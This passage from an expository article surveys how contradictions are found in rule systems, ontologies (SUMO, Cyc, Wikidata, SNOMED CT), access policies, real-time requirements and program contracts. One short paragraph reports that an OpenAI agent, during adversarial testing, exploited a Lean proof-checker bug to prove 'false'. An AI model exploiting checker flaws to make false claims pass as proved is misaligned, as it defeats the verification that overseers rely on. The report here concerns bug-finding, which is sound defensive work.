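These rules can all be true together, but they lead to a contradiction if a patient complains of colicky pain and the doctor records the pain as continuous. The first rule then implies that the pain is colicky, the third that the patient has abdominal pain, and the second that the pain is not colicky. The three rules and two facts form a minimal inconsistent set of five. Testing the rules alone would not reveal the problem, because the contradiction arises only when both facts are present.

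Bezem showed that checking rules like these for contradictions is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The rules look like Horn clauses, which a computer can check in linear time, but an expert system also assumes that each attribute has exactly one value from a fixed list. If an attribute has only two possible values, ruling out one establishes the other, which introduces either-or choices that Horn clauses cannot express. Bezem added the value "undefined", so that an attribute can go without a proper value. This makes a fast check possible, but the system can no longer reach a conclusion by eliminating the alternatives.

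### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

When a program does derive a contradiction, its users need to know which statements led to it. McAllester, in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the usual solution to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle split the program into a part that draws conclusions and a "truth maintenance system" that records the reasons for each one. When a contradiction appears, the system follows these records back to the premises behind it. If someone then withdraws a premise, the system also withdraws whatever depended on it.

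Many truth maintenance systems derive conclusions by unit propagation, the method that SAT solvers use between guesses. Unit propagation takes linear time for clauses. A system that relies on it can explain the contradictions it finds, but it can miss others, such as the one in the host's three premises.

De Kleer introduced the assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). An ATMS keeps track of many sets of assumptions at once, which is useful for diagnosing faults. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) uses the example of a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. With the given inputs, each multiplier should output 6. The first adder adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second adds those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both adders should output 12. The second adder outputs 12, but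 the first outputs 10.

The assumptions are that each of the five components works. The ATMS gives every conclusion a label, which lists each minimal set of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. The conclusion "the first adder outputs 12" has two such sets:

- Multipliers 1 and 2 and the first adder work.
- Multipliers 1 and 3 and both adders work. The second adder outputs 12 and receives 6 from multiplier 3, so multiplier 2 must be supplying 6, whether or not it is in good order.

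Since the first adder actually outputs 10, neither set of assumptions can be entirely true. De Kleer calls such sets "nogoods". A diagnosis must include at least one component from each. A fault in either multiplier 1 or the first adder would be enough to explain the reading. If both work, multiplier 2 must be faulty, along with either multiplier 3 or the second adder.

The ATMS can continue without choosing between these diagnoses. It removes the nogoods from every label and keeps the conclusions that another set of assumptions still supports. In de Kleer's view, earlier systems required a consistent database because finding the conclusions affected by a contradiction took a lot of computation. Labels make those conclusions easy to look up, so the contradiction can stay in the database.

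### Why the labels grow

The labels can become very large. If a conclusion needs two others, and each of those has two alternative sets of assumptions, there are four ways to combine them. If it needs 20 others, there are 2²⁰, or about a million. The system discards any set that contains another set in the same label. This often removes many of the combinations, but sometimes none.

Provan's example of the worst case is parity, as in a lamp that is on when an odd number of switches are up. Flipping any switch changes the lamp, so a set of assumptions that guarantees the lamp is on must fix the position of every switch. No such set contains another, so all of them are minimal and the label must include them all. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets, which is 524,288 for 20 switches and about 550 billion for 40. The difficulty comes from asking for every minimal explanation, since finding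 one only requires putting one switch up and leaving the rest down.

Provan also argues that this growth is typical, because almost all Boolean functions have exponentially many minimal sets. But almost all Boolean functions of *n* variables also take exponentially long to write down, so nobody could enter them into a knowledge base. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often the problem occurs in knowledge bases that people actually write.

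Label explosions did occur in practice, and DeCoste and Collins (1991) describe them in *CATMS* as a known obstacle. They propose shortening the labels when some assumptions imply others, by leaving out sets the system can reconstruct later. This adds work whenever someone asks a question. McAllester explains that people use the exponential ATMS instead of a linear method because it is faster in applications where the labels stay small. The ATMS also lists the minimal explanations, which propagation alone does not provide.

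### Restricting the language

Another approach is to choose a language in which a complete check is always fast. In 1984, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque compared two languages for describing classes of things that differed by one feature. In the smaller language, a description could combine conditions such as "has a child" and "all of whose friends are happy", and a program could determine in polynomial time whether one description was a special case of another. The larger language could also restrict a relation, as in "friends who have a child". This made the problem coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as recognising inconsistent sets of clauses.

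Suppose all of Ann's friends who have a child are happy, and all of her friends whose children are all doctors are happy. Then all her friends are happy. The first statement covers those with a child, and the second covers those without, because someone with no children has no child who isn't a doctor. The program has to split the friends into two cases to infer this, even though the language has no word for "or". With enough statements of this kind, the number of combinations of cases can grow exponentially.

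Levesque and Brachman presented this as a general trade-off between how much a language can express and how quickly a program can reason in it. Their work helped start research on description logics, a family of languages for classes and relations that limit first-order logic enough to keep consistency decidable. An ontology in such a language might contain these statements:

| | Statement | In description logic |
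|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every food truck is a restaurant | FoodTruck ⊑ Restaurant |
| 2 | Every food truck is a vehicle | FoodTruck ⊑ Vehicle |
| 3 | Every restaurant occupies a building | Restaurant ⊑ ∃occupies.Building |
| 4 | Whatever occupies a building is a fixed site | ∃occupies.Building ⊑ FixedSite |
| 5 | Nothing is both a fixed site and a vehicle | FixedSite ⊓ Vehicle ⊑ ⊥ |

The symbol ⊑ means that everything in the first class is also in the second, and ⊥ is the class with no members. Statements 1, 3 and 4 imply that every food truck is a fixed site, and statement 2 implies that it is also a vehicle. Statement 5 rules out anything being both, so there cannot be any food trucks. The five statements are still consistent, since they are all true in a world without food trucks, but adding "Rosie's is a food truck" makes the ontology inconsistent. As with HEPAR, the definitions pass a consistency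 test until somebody uses them, so ontology builders also test whether each class could have a member.

Real ontologies have the same defect. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) reports that 39 classes in HQDM, a general ontology, cannot have any members. They include employment, ownership and transfer of ownership. The original design treated relationships as things in their own right, and the translation into a description logic added statements that certain categories do not overlap. A reader would not notice the resulting conflict in the class hierarchy as its builders wrote it. The study found no such classes in two other general ontologies when it tested each on its own.

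### SNOMED CT and the cost of OWL

The food-truck statements belong to the EL family of description logics, which allows "and" and "there is" but not "or", general negation or "only". A reasoner for EL repeatedly adds statements of the form "every *A* is a *B*" or "every *A* has relation *r* to some *B*", without guessing or splitting into cases. With *n* class descriptions and *m* relations, there are at most *n*² statements of the first form and *mn*² of the second, so the reasoner finishes in a polynomial number of steps. If it derives that every *A* is in the empty class, *A* cannot have members.

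SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, uses a language of this family and has more than 350,000 concepts. In 2006, the CEL reasoner took about half an hour to classify it, which means working out every subclass relationship that follows from the definitions. By 2011, the ELK reasoner could do this in about 5 seconds, so the number of statements is no obstacle here.

But this check could not have found a contradiction, because SNOMED CT does not use negation or declare classes disjoint (having no members in common), and without either, a set of definitions is always satisfiable. Its errors appear as false conclusions instead. In 2008, Franz Baader and Boontawee Suntisrivaraporn discussed a version in which amputating a finger counted as a kind of amputating an arm. A surgeon would spot this mistake, but it doesn't contradict anything in the ontology. OWL 2 EL, the standard web language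 based on this family, does allow disjointness statements, and the check still runs in polynomial time, but builders have to write those statements.

The full language, OWL 2 DL, adds features such as "or", "not", "only", and counting. Checking consistency in it is N2EXPTIME-complete, which means the problem is among the hardest that a guessing machine of the kind used in Cook's proof can solve in doubly exponential time. Such a bound has the form 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which already has 309 digits when *n* = 10. Some problems solvable within this bound provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, and checking consistency in OWL 2 DL is at least as hard as any of them, so no polynomial method for it exists. Unlike the hardness of satisfiability, this does not depend on an unproved assumption. The result concerns the worst case, and reasoners for the full language classify many real ontologies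 quickly because few of them combine its features in the most difficult way.

### Contradictions in SUMO and Cyc

The builders of the largest general-purpose ontologies wanted to express more than a description logic can. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) has around 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements. Its language goes slightly beyond first-order logic, so no program can decide in general whether such a collection is consistent. Pease and Schulz, in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, add that SUMO is far too big for model-finding programs, which could otherwise have shown that it is consistent.

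Running a theorem prover on all of SUMO rarely finds a contradiction, because the prover spends too much of its search on irrelevant statements. In a 2009 prover competition, however, programs found contradictions after selecting the statements relevant to a particular question. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, by Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, turns this into a method. Their tool picks a symbol, collects statements that contain it, adds statements that help define the symbols in those, and gives the resulting subset to a prover. If the prover finds a contradiction in any subset, the whole knowledge base is inconsistent.

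The researchers tried this on a version of SUMO with 55,588 formulas, making 48,600 attempts of 3 seconds each. The prover showed that 653 subsets were inconsistent. The researchers extracted 67 distinct sets of conflicting statements from its proofs, and all of them contained the same faulty formula. This formula defined the union of two classes using the relation "instance" where it should have used "member". After they removed it, the tool found no more contradictions.

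The rest of SUMO may still be inconsistent, because the prover ran out of time on 41,381 of the attempts (85%). It found 6,566 subsets to be consistent, but a contradiction could involve statements from several of them. Schulz and colleagues also applied the method to part of OpenCyc, the public version of the Cyc knowledge base, and found two inconsistencies that a pairwise check would probably have missed, one involving 7 statements and the other 20. The smaller one included statements that mixed up things that exist in time with regions on a map.

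Pease and Schulz later repeated the search on the full SUMO, which came to 2,094,675 formulas after translation. They generated 45,387 subsets, and testing them took more than a day. One subset yielded a contradiction with a 120-step proof. A rule that anything located in an air stream is a gas led to the conclusion that the United Nations is a gas, while other statements implied that it is not. They removed statements from the proof one at a time to see which were essential. The rule about air streams was essential, but other organisations or groups could have taken the place of the United Nations. Pease and Schulz changed "located in" to "part of" in the rule, because a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas.

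The printed formula also uses different variables in its condition and its conclusion. Read literally, it means that if anything is located in an air stream, everything is a gas. This may be only a misprint in the article. If SUMO contained the same error, that would explain how the United Nations came to appear in the proof, and the error would need a separate correction.

According to Pease and Schulz, better provers have uncovered a few contradictions in SUMO in a typical year, and people used it productively in the meantime. A proof that uses only a consistent part of the ontology is unaffected by a contradiction elsewhere. Anyone reading the proof can also see whether it used the question. If it didn't, the prover found a contradiction in the ontology alone, so the answer is worthless, but the builders have found something to fix.

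### Ten million violations in Wikidata

Wikidata, the knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is far larger than SUMO but much simpler. Patel-Schneider and Doğan report in *Wikidata as a Challenge for Rule Systems* that it had more than 118 million items in September 2025 and about 1.65 billion statements earlier that year. It has no built-in inference. Editors can state that two classes are disjoint, but the software does not stop anyone from putting an item in both. Outside programs have to find these conflicts with database queries.

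Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, ran these queries in the summer of 2024. They found 7,027 pairs of classes that editors had declared disjoint. Only 51 of these pairs shared a subclass, but the violations were very numerous:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---:|
| Classes placed under both members of a disjoint pair | 86,042 |
| Items placed in both members of a disjoint pair | 9,951,333 |
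| "Culprits", the most general classes placed under both members | 14,480 |

These totals count a class or item once for each pair it violates. The culprits matter because every subclass of a culprit inherits its problem. For example, "bow" was under both "gun" and "draft weapon", which editors had declared disjoint. Correcting "bow" would very likely correct its 26 subclasses too.

Most of the culprits had a common cause higher in the class hierarchy. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for the physical molecule. The class "gene" was only under "abstract entity", but editors had also placed 10,656 kinds of gene, nearly three quarters of the culprits, under "concrete object". Doğan and Patel-Schneider calculated that removing the links that make "gene" abstract would resolve all of these. They had not yet made the change, so this is a prediction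 from the class structure.

The query cannot identify which link is wrong. The researchers kept "biological sequence" abstract, following another ontology that classified it as data. It had caused around 50,000 subclass violations before the main count. Sometimes the disjointness statement was wrong. For example, editors had divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which leaves no correct class for a seaplane.

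Finding these violations mostly requires following links up the class hierarchy, which takes polynomial time, although the official query service was so slow that the researchers had to use a faster one. The check covers only the disjointness that editors have declared, not whether all of Wikidata's statements can be true together. Patel-Schneider and Doğan note that it may miss a few cases even of declared disjointness, because some properties imply others that the usual queries leave out. Deciding what each culprit was supposed to mean is the slow part and requires a person who knows the subject.

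### Consistency within a context

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 as an attempt to write down common sense. Its builders divide its statements into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, and aim for consistency only within each one. One microtheory can contain "vampires do not exist" while another, about the novel *Dracula*, contains "Dracula is a vampire". A microtheory can inherit statements from more general ones, so the one about the novel need not repeat that people have parents.

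Dividing a knowledge base into microtheories makes many checks smaller and removes contradictions that were only differences of context. It doesn't make the language easier to reason in, and a single microtheory can still be too difficult to check completely. The builders also give up the ability to combine everything the system contains. To answer a question that draws on medicine and law, someone has to decide which statements apply in both contexts, and those statements may contradict each other even if each microtheory is consistent. The division can also hide a mistake when two microtheories disagree about the same fact.

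### Reasoning with the contradiction in place

A program that uses a paraconsistent logic can leave a contradiction in its records. In a version that Nuel Belnap proposed for computers in 1977, a statement can be true, false, both or neither, depending on what people have told the computer. Suppose one source says that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another says the opposite. The statement *A*, "the patient is allergic", is then both true and false. This makes ¬*A* at least true, and also "*A* or *B*" for any unrelated *B*. But *B* can be false only, so the classical argument that derives *B* from the contradiction fails at its last step, which infers *B* from "*A* or *B*" and ¬*A*.

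The step that Belnap's logic gives up is often useful. If a car's fault is in the battery or the fuse, and the battery is fine, a mechanic concludes that the fault is in the fuse. Belnap's logic does not permit this inference even when the records about the car contain no contradiction, because it leaves open that the statement about the battery is both true and false. The logic also makes the consistency check pointless, because giving every variable the value "both" satisfies any list of clauses. Some later logics restore the inference by assuming that as few statements as possible are contradictory, but a program then has to search again for where the contradictions could be.

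### Revising the list

One can also remove statements until the rest are consistent. Nebel points out that belief revision is at least as hard as satisfiability, because any method must find out whether the new information conflicts with the old. It can be harder if the reasoner is cautious. Such a reasoner might consider every part of the old list that is consistent with the new information and can't take another old statement without contradiction, and believe only what follows from every one of these parts. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that working out what this reasoner believes is Π₂ᵖ-complete, a class one level above NP and coNP. As far as anyone knows, even a program that could answer every satisfiability question instantly would still need exponential time, because there can be exponentially many parts to consider.

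Revision takes much less computation if the owner of the list ranks the statements by importance. A program can then go down the list and keep each statement that is consistent with the new information and everything kept so far. A list of *n* statements needs at most *n* consistency checks, and if the statements are all Horn clauses, the whole procedure takes polynomial time. But the result depends on the ranking, which the owner has to supply.

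How people write the list also matters. If "the shop is open and the bus is running" is one entry, evidence that the shop is closed also removes the information about the bus, which would have been kept if the two facts were separate entries. Treating every logical consequence as an entry does not help because, as Nebel notes, the cautious method would then discard all the old beliefs whenever new information contradicted them.

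### Answers that hold in every repair

Database researchers apply the same cautious idea without changing the data. Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed in 1999 that a database should return only the answers that hold in every repair, meaning every consistent version that differs from the original as little as possible. If one record gives Ann's year of birth as 1980 and another as 1981, each repair keeps one of them. The database can then report that she was born in the 1980s, but not in which year. If a thousand people each have two conflicting records, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ repairs, but a question about Ann depends only on her records. For many kinds of question, an ordinary database query can find the answer without listing the repairs.

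Other short questions are much harder. Suppose a company has several conflicting home towns on file for each employee and each customer, and someone asks whether any employee lives in the same town as any customer. The answer is "yes" in every repair unless one town can be picked for each person so that no employee shares a town with a customer. This is possible exactly when each town can be reserved for employees or for customers so that everyone has at least one town on file that is reserved for their group. Let *t*₁ mean "town 1 is for employees", and similarly for the other towns. An employee with towns 1, 2 and 3 on file gives the clause (*t*₁ ∨ *t*₂ ∨ *t*₃), and a customer with towns 1, 4 and 5 gives (¬*t*₁ ∨ ¬*t*₄ ∨ ¬*t*₅). Satisfiability is NP-complete even when every clause is all positive or all negative, as here, so deciding whether the answer is "yes" in every repair is coNP-complete.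 More complicated constraints can raise the complexity to Π₂ᵖ.

A faster rule uses only the records that appear in every repair. If the constraints forbid certain pairs of records, a program can find those records in polynomial time by discarding every record that conflicts with another. The program could not then give even the decade of Ann's birth, because it would have discarded both of her records.

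## Formal specifications

A formal specification is a list of statements, written in logic, about what a program or device must do. As with a knowledge base, anyone can read the statements, but they describe how something should behave instead of how the world is. If they contradict each other, there may be no product that satisfies them all. Sometimes a contradiction instead means that every product satisfies them, so a faulty program passes as proved correct.

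### A contract that no input can meet

Many specifications are contracts for a single function. Preconditions state what must hold when the function starts, and postconditions state what must hold when it finishes. Suppose one engineer writes a contract for withdrawing money from an account and limits the amount to 500 euros. A second engineer adds a minimum of 10 euros but enters it in cents, as 1000, so no amount can satisfy both conditions.

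```
requires  amount ≤ 500
requires  amount ≥ 1000
ensures   new_balance = balance − amount
```

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a function meets its contract. Here it has to prove that if the amount is at most 500 and at least 1000, the new balance is correct. No amount satisfies both conditions, so the implication is true whatever the function does. Even a function that doubled the customer's balance would pass. Logicians call such an implication vacuously true. It is another case of explosion, in which everything follows from contradictory assumptions.

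The damage depends on where the contradiction is. If the engineers also verify the code that calls this function, they will soon notice the mistake, because the verifier can never show that a call satisfies both preconditions. A contradiction among the axioms that describe a software library is worse, because the verifier can use those axioms in every proof and nothing in the program has to establish them.

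Several verifiers therefore include a test for contradictory assumptions. In the simplest test, the verifier tries to prove "false" from the assumptions alone, which is possible only if they contradict each other. This is called a smoke test in Boogie, a verification system from Microsoft, and in Frama-C, which checks C programs. Both can repeat the test at many points in the code, because a contradiction may arise only on one branch. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can warn when a proof never used the statement it was supposed to establish. SUMO's builders relied on the same sign to recognise worthless answers.

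If the verifier fails to prove "false", the assumptions may still be inconsistent, because most verifiers allow quantifiers and no program can decide consistency for first-order logic in general. Finding an input that satisfies all the preconditions shows that they are consistent. For contracts as simple as this one, a solver finds such an input almost instantly if there is one.

### Amazon's access policies

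Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, write policies that determine who may read or change their files. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas for SMT solvers.

A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain requests. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Two statements can disagree about a request without producing a contradiction, because a denial always takes precedence. The owner needs to know whether the policy matches their intentions, and to test that, Zelkova needs a second formula to compare with the policy.

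Backes and colleagues give the example of two policies for a university course. Policy *X* lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. If *p* is the person and *r* is the file, the formulas are roughly:

- *X*: (*p* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))
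- *Y*: *r* is in the course folder ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = answers)

A solver checks whether *Y* allows everything that *X* allows by looking for a request that satisfies *X* ∧ ¬*Y*. No possible request does, so *Y* allows everything that *X* does. But *Y* ∧ ¬*X* is consistent, which means *Y* also allows something that *X* does not. For example, *Y* lets a stranger read the answers, which the lecturer presumably did not want.

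Zelkova answers other questions in the same way, such as whether anyone on the internet can write to a file store, or whether people can read certain files only from the university's network. For the second question, the administrator writes a policy that allows reading those files only from that network and allows all other actions from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything that this one doesn't.

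Some mistakes in a policy are hard to see by reading it. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both of which let anyone send messages if they come from a source called "mytopic". In one policy, the operator in the condition means "if the request names a source, the source is mytopic". A request that names no source satisfies this vacuously, so anyone can send messages to the queue. A simple search for policies that admit "anyone" would treat both alike, but Zelkova marks only the faulty one as public.

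### Why the policy questions stay easy

These questions are very hard in theory. Policies can contain wildcards, such as "cs240/\*" for every file in a folder, which make the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

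Backes and colleagues found that, in practice, 99% of a million randomly chosen questions took less than 160 milliseconds each. Zelkova was then handling between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day. According to SoS-VO's *Zelkova*, the abstract of a talk given five years after the launch, the volume had grown to over a billion solver queries a day.

Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer, and data on which solver finished first help explain the speed. One of the solvers, Z3Automata, specialises in complicated text patterns. It was never the fastest in a million cases where the formula was inconsistent. In the researchers' experience, the contradiction in these cases always lay among the simple comparisons, so the other solvers could ignore the patterns. When the formula was consistent, a solver had to satisfy the patterns as well, but Z3Automata was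 still the fastest in only 525 cases out of a million.

A general-purpose solver can fail even on a short question. The other two solvers both failed to determine whether any text matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". The answer is "no", because the second pattern only drops the requirement that a "b" comes straight after the "a". If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown".

Getting a precise answer also requires specifying the question precisely. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that one of Zelkova's criteria for "public" is access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. Counting addresses is difficult to express in a form that all the solvers support. AWS has also created another policy language, Cedar, which it says was built for analysis from the start.

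*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk whose speakers built a simplified tool based on Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. But the message queue example suggests that reasoning about what a policy means catches errors that a search for suspicious words would miss, though it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Checking a chatbot against a rule book

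AWS applies similar methods to text from language models. Its Automated Reasoning checks, part of the Amazon Bedrock service, became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and a language model translates it into logical rules that the customer can review. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims, and a solver checks them against the rules.

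AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case rather than an average. The solver's deductions are exact, so most of the risk lies in the translations. If the model mistranslates a clause in the handbook, the solver will enforce the wrong rule.

Two questions to a solver are enough to distinguish the main outcomes:

| Given the rules and premises, can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
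|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable: the rules leave it open |
| No | No | Impossible |

AWS's documentation uses "impossible" for cases where the rules conflict with each other or with the premises. Suppose a handbook states that every full-time employee may take parental leave, and also that nobody may take it in their first year. These rules are consistent as long as every full-time employee has worked there for at least a year. They conflict when a question is about a full-time employee who started six months ago, much as HEPAR's rules conflicted only for some patients. A system that checked only whether a claim could be false would approve any answer about this employee. Having "impossible" as a separate result prevents this, but somebody at the company still has to decide which rule to change.

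### Ten seconds and six seconds

Requirements for devices often include time limits, and these can conflict even when the requirements pass an ordinary consistency test. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, use the example of a car with infrared lamps and a diagnostic request that tests them. In slightly simplified form, the requirements are:

1. If the request becomes active while the lamps are off, the lamps must come on within 10 seconds.
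2. The lamps must stay off until at least 6 seconds after the request was last active.

Both requirements are easy to meet if the request is brief, since the lamps can come on after 8 seconds. But if the request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14 to meet the first requirement and stay off until second 16 to meet the second. The device can comply with both up to second 14, but after that it breaks one of them whether the lamps are on or off.

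Post and colleagues call a set of requirements real-time inconsistent, or rt-inconsistent, if some finite history violates none of them but every continuation of that history violates at least one. The two requirements are consistent in the ordinary sense, because both are true if nobody ever sends the request.

Engineers can sometimes remove an rt-inconsistency by adding a statement, which never removes an ordinary inconsistency. Here, they could add that the request never lasts longer than 3 seconds and that at least 10 seconds pass before it returns. The lamps can then always come on between 9 and 10 seconds after the request begins. Alternatively, the engineers could delete or weaken the second requirement.

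To find these conflicts, the researchers translate each requirement into an automaton, a diagram of states with clocks that measure how long the device has been in each one. They combine the automata and use the program Uppaal to search for a state from which no further step is possible. The combined automaton can grow exponentially with the number of requirements.

They tried this on requirements for six software components at Bosch, the German engineering company. People had already reviewed all six sets thoroughly, and a formal check confirmed that each set was consistent in the ordinary sense.

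| Requirements | Time for Uppaal's search | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 9 | 37 seconds | rt-inconsistent |
| 10 | 28 min 49 s | rt-inconsistent |
| 10 | 1 h 16 min | rt-inconsistent |
| 13 | under 1 second | rt-consistent |
| 16 | under 1 second | rt-consistent |
| 17 | out of memory | unknown |

Bosch's engineers confirmed the errors in the three rt-inconsistent sets and repaired them. In one set, they deleted two requirements, changed five and added seven. The times show that the number of requirements is a poor predictor of difficulty, because some requirements multiply the number of states, while others, such as "the request is active only while diagnosis is running", rule states out. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* describes a later feasibility study by Post and Hoenicke in which the longest run took over 90 minutes and some runs again ran out of memory.

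### Seven hundred requirements

Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, made the check practical for much larger sets of requirements by giving up completeness. They translate the requirements into a program that simulates them one after another, which avoids building the combined automaton. A program verifier then searches for a history that obeys every requirement but leaves the device stuck. To keep this manageable, the tool looks only for conflicts between two timed requirements, while taking all the untimed ones into account.

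The researchers applied the tool to requirements for ten devices at Bosch, with between 26 and 701 requirements each. It found 300 rt-inconsistencies, and 19 checks timed out. One set of 100 requirements had 109 conflicts, which the tool found in three and a half minutes. The largest set had 545 timed requirements, which form 148,240 pairs. The tool took a little over four hours on this set and found no rt-inconsistency.

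That last result does not prove that the largest set is rt-consistent, because the tool, like any pairwise check, would miss a conflict that arises only when three timed requirements are combined. Langenfeld and colleagues expect most conflicts to involve only a few requirements. This is plausible but hard to confirm without the complete check. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) proposes other partial checks for the same reason.

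The tool also checks for vacuous requirements, using a test that Post, Hoenicke and Podelski introduced in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (2011). For example, if one requirement is that a warning signal never occurs, and another is that the motor stops for two seconds after the signal, the second can never take effect. The second requirement may be unnecessary, or the first may be a mistake. The tool found nine vacuous requirements at Bosch.

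Bosch classified 100 of the roughly 310 findings as major issues, although people had reviewed the requirements several times. The remaining findings were still awaiting classification, and newer requirements had already replaced the ones they concerned. Translating the original sentences into logic was a large task involving about 5,000 variables. Nearly 70% of all the problems found during the project, including typos and duplicates, led to corrections in the requirements, and the rest led to corrections in the translation.

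### Can they be true, and can a device make them true?

Theorists usually study such questions in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. LTL adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to propositional logic, so a formula describes an endless sequence of steps instead of a single situation. A formula is satisfiable if at least one sequence makes it true. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete.

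Satisfiable LTL formulas may not have short certificates like those for propositional clauses. A short formula can describe a counter with *n* binary digits that starts at zero, goes up by one at each step and must reach its highest value. Any sequence that satisfies the formula takes about 2ⁿ steps to reach that value, and writing out those steps would take exponential space. A program can still decide whether a formula is satisfiable in polynomial memory, because it can explore possible sequences without storing them in full.

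A specification for a device should meet a stronger condition than satisfiability, because the device controls only some of the variables. It should be realizable, which means that there is a strategy for choosing the outputs, based only on past and present inputs, that satisfies the specification for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, the requirement that a lamp is on exactly when someone will press a button at the next step is satisfiable, because there are sequences in which the lamp and the button match. But it is not realizable, because the device would have to predict what people do.

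Satisfiability requires only one sequence that meets the specification, so the inputs can be chosen to help, while realizability requires a strategy that works for all inputs. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding realizability for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. No polynomial-time method can therefore exist, and as with the full language OWL 2 DL, this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

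Restricting the language helps here too. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a class of LTL specifications for which a program can decide realizability in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The number of states can still be exponential in the number of variables, so the running time can be too, but that is far better than doubly exponential time.

Rt-consistency is a different condition, which requires every permitted history, including those in which the device has already made a bad choice, to have at least one acceptable continuation. That continuation may depend on favourable inputs. The difference matters for the repair to the lamp requirements. If a mechanic sends the diagnostic request by holding down a button, the device cannot ensure that the request ends within 3 seconds. The added statements are then assumptions about the mechanic, and the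 specification guarantees nothing if the mechanic breaks them.

### The axioms behind the proofs

Every proof about a program also relies on general axioms, such as those of arithmetic or set theory. If these were inconsistent, a proof could succeed for any program. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about this. Suppose a theory *T* meets three conditions:

- A program can list its axioms.
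- It contains enough arithmetic to express and carry out basic reasoning about its own proofs.
- It is consistent.

Then *T* cannot prove the standard formula that expresses its own consistency.

The proof uses a sentence *G* that is equivalent, within *T*, to "*G* has no proof in *T*". If *T* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*. This reasoning can be carried out in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* is consistent, then *G*". If *T* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which a consistent *T* cannot do.

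The theorem rules out a proof of *T*'s consistency within *T*, but such a proof would give little reassurance, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Proofs from other theories remain possible. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, is consistent, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. Ordinary set theory also proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of many weaker theories. The theorem does not apply to a finite list of propositional beliefs, because such a list contains no arithmetic, so Cherniak's reasoner faces only the problem of computation.

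Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply the theorem to proof checkers such as Lean, which mathematicians and engineers use. Suppose someone proves in *T* that a program never breaks a safety rule, whatever the input. If this were false, the program would break the rule on some input after a finite number of steps, and *T* could prove that by following the run. *T* would then prove a contradiction. So if *T* is consistent, the safety statement is true. Each such proof depends on the assumption that *T* is consistent, which *T* cannot prove. This assumption is the same for every program, and logicians have studied it for a century.

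Errors in the proof checker are a more immediate problem. According to Kang and Kim, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a bug in its proof checker that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of these to prove "false" in two different ways. Such a bug has the same effect as contradictory axioms, because any statement then has an apparent proof. But it has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem, and programmers can fix it.

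### Contracts written by language models

Writing contracts takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to give the task to language models. A contract can be wrong in four basic ways, and a verifier is much better at exposing some of them than others:

| Error | Effect on the proof | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Easier | No input qualifies |
| Postcondition too weak | Easier | Any result is acceptable |
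| Precondition too weak | Harder | Every input qualifies |
| Postcondition too strong | Harder | No result is acceptable |

Errors that make a proof harder often cause it to fail, which alerts the engineer, but errors that make it easier can go unnoticed. The contradictory contract for withdrawals is the extreme case of a precondition that is too strong.

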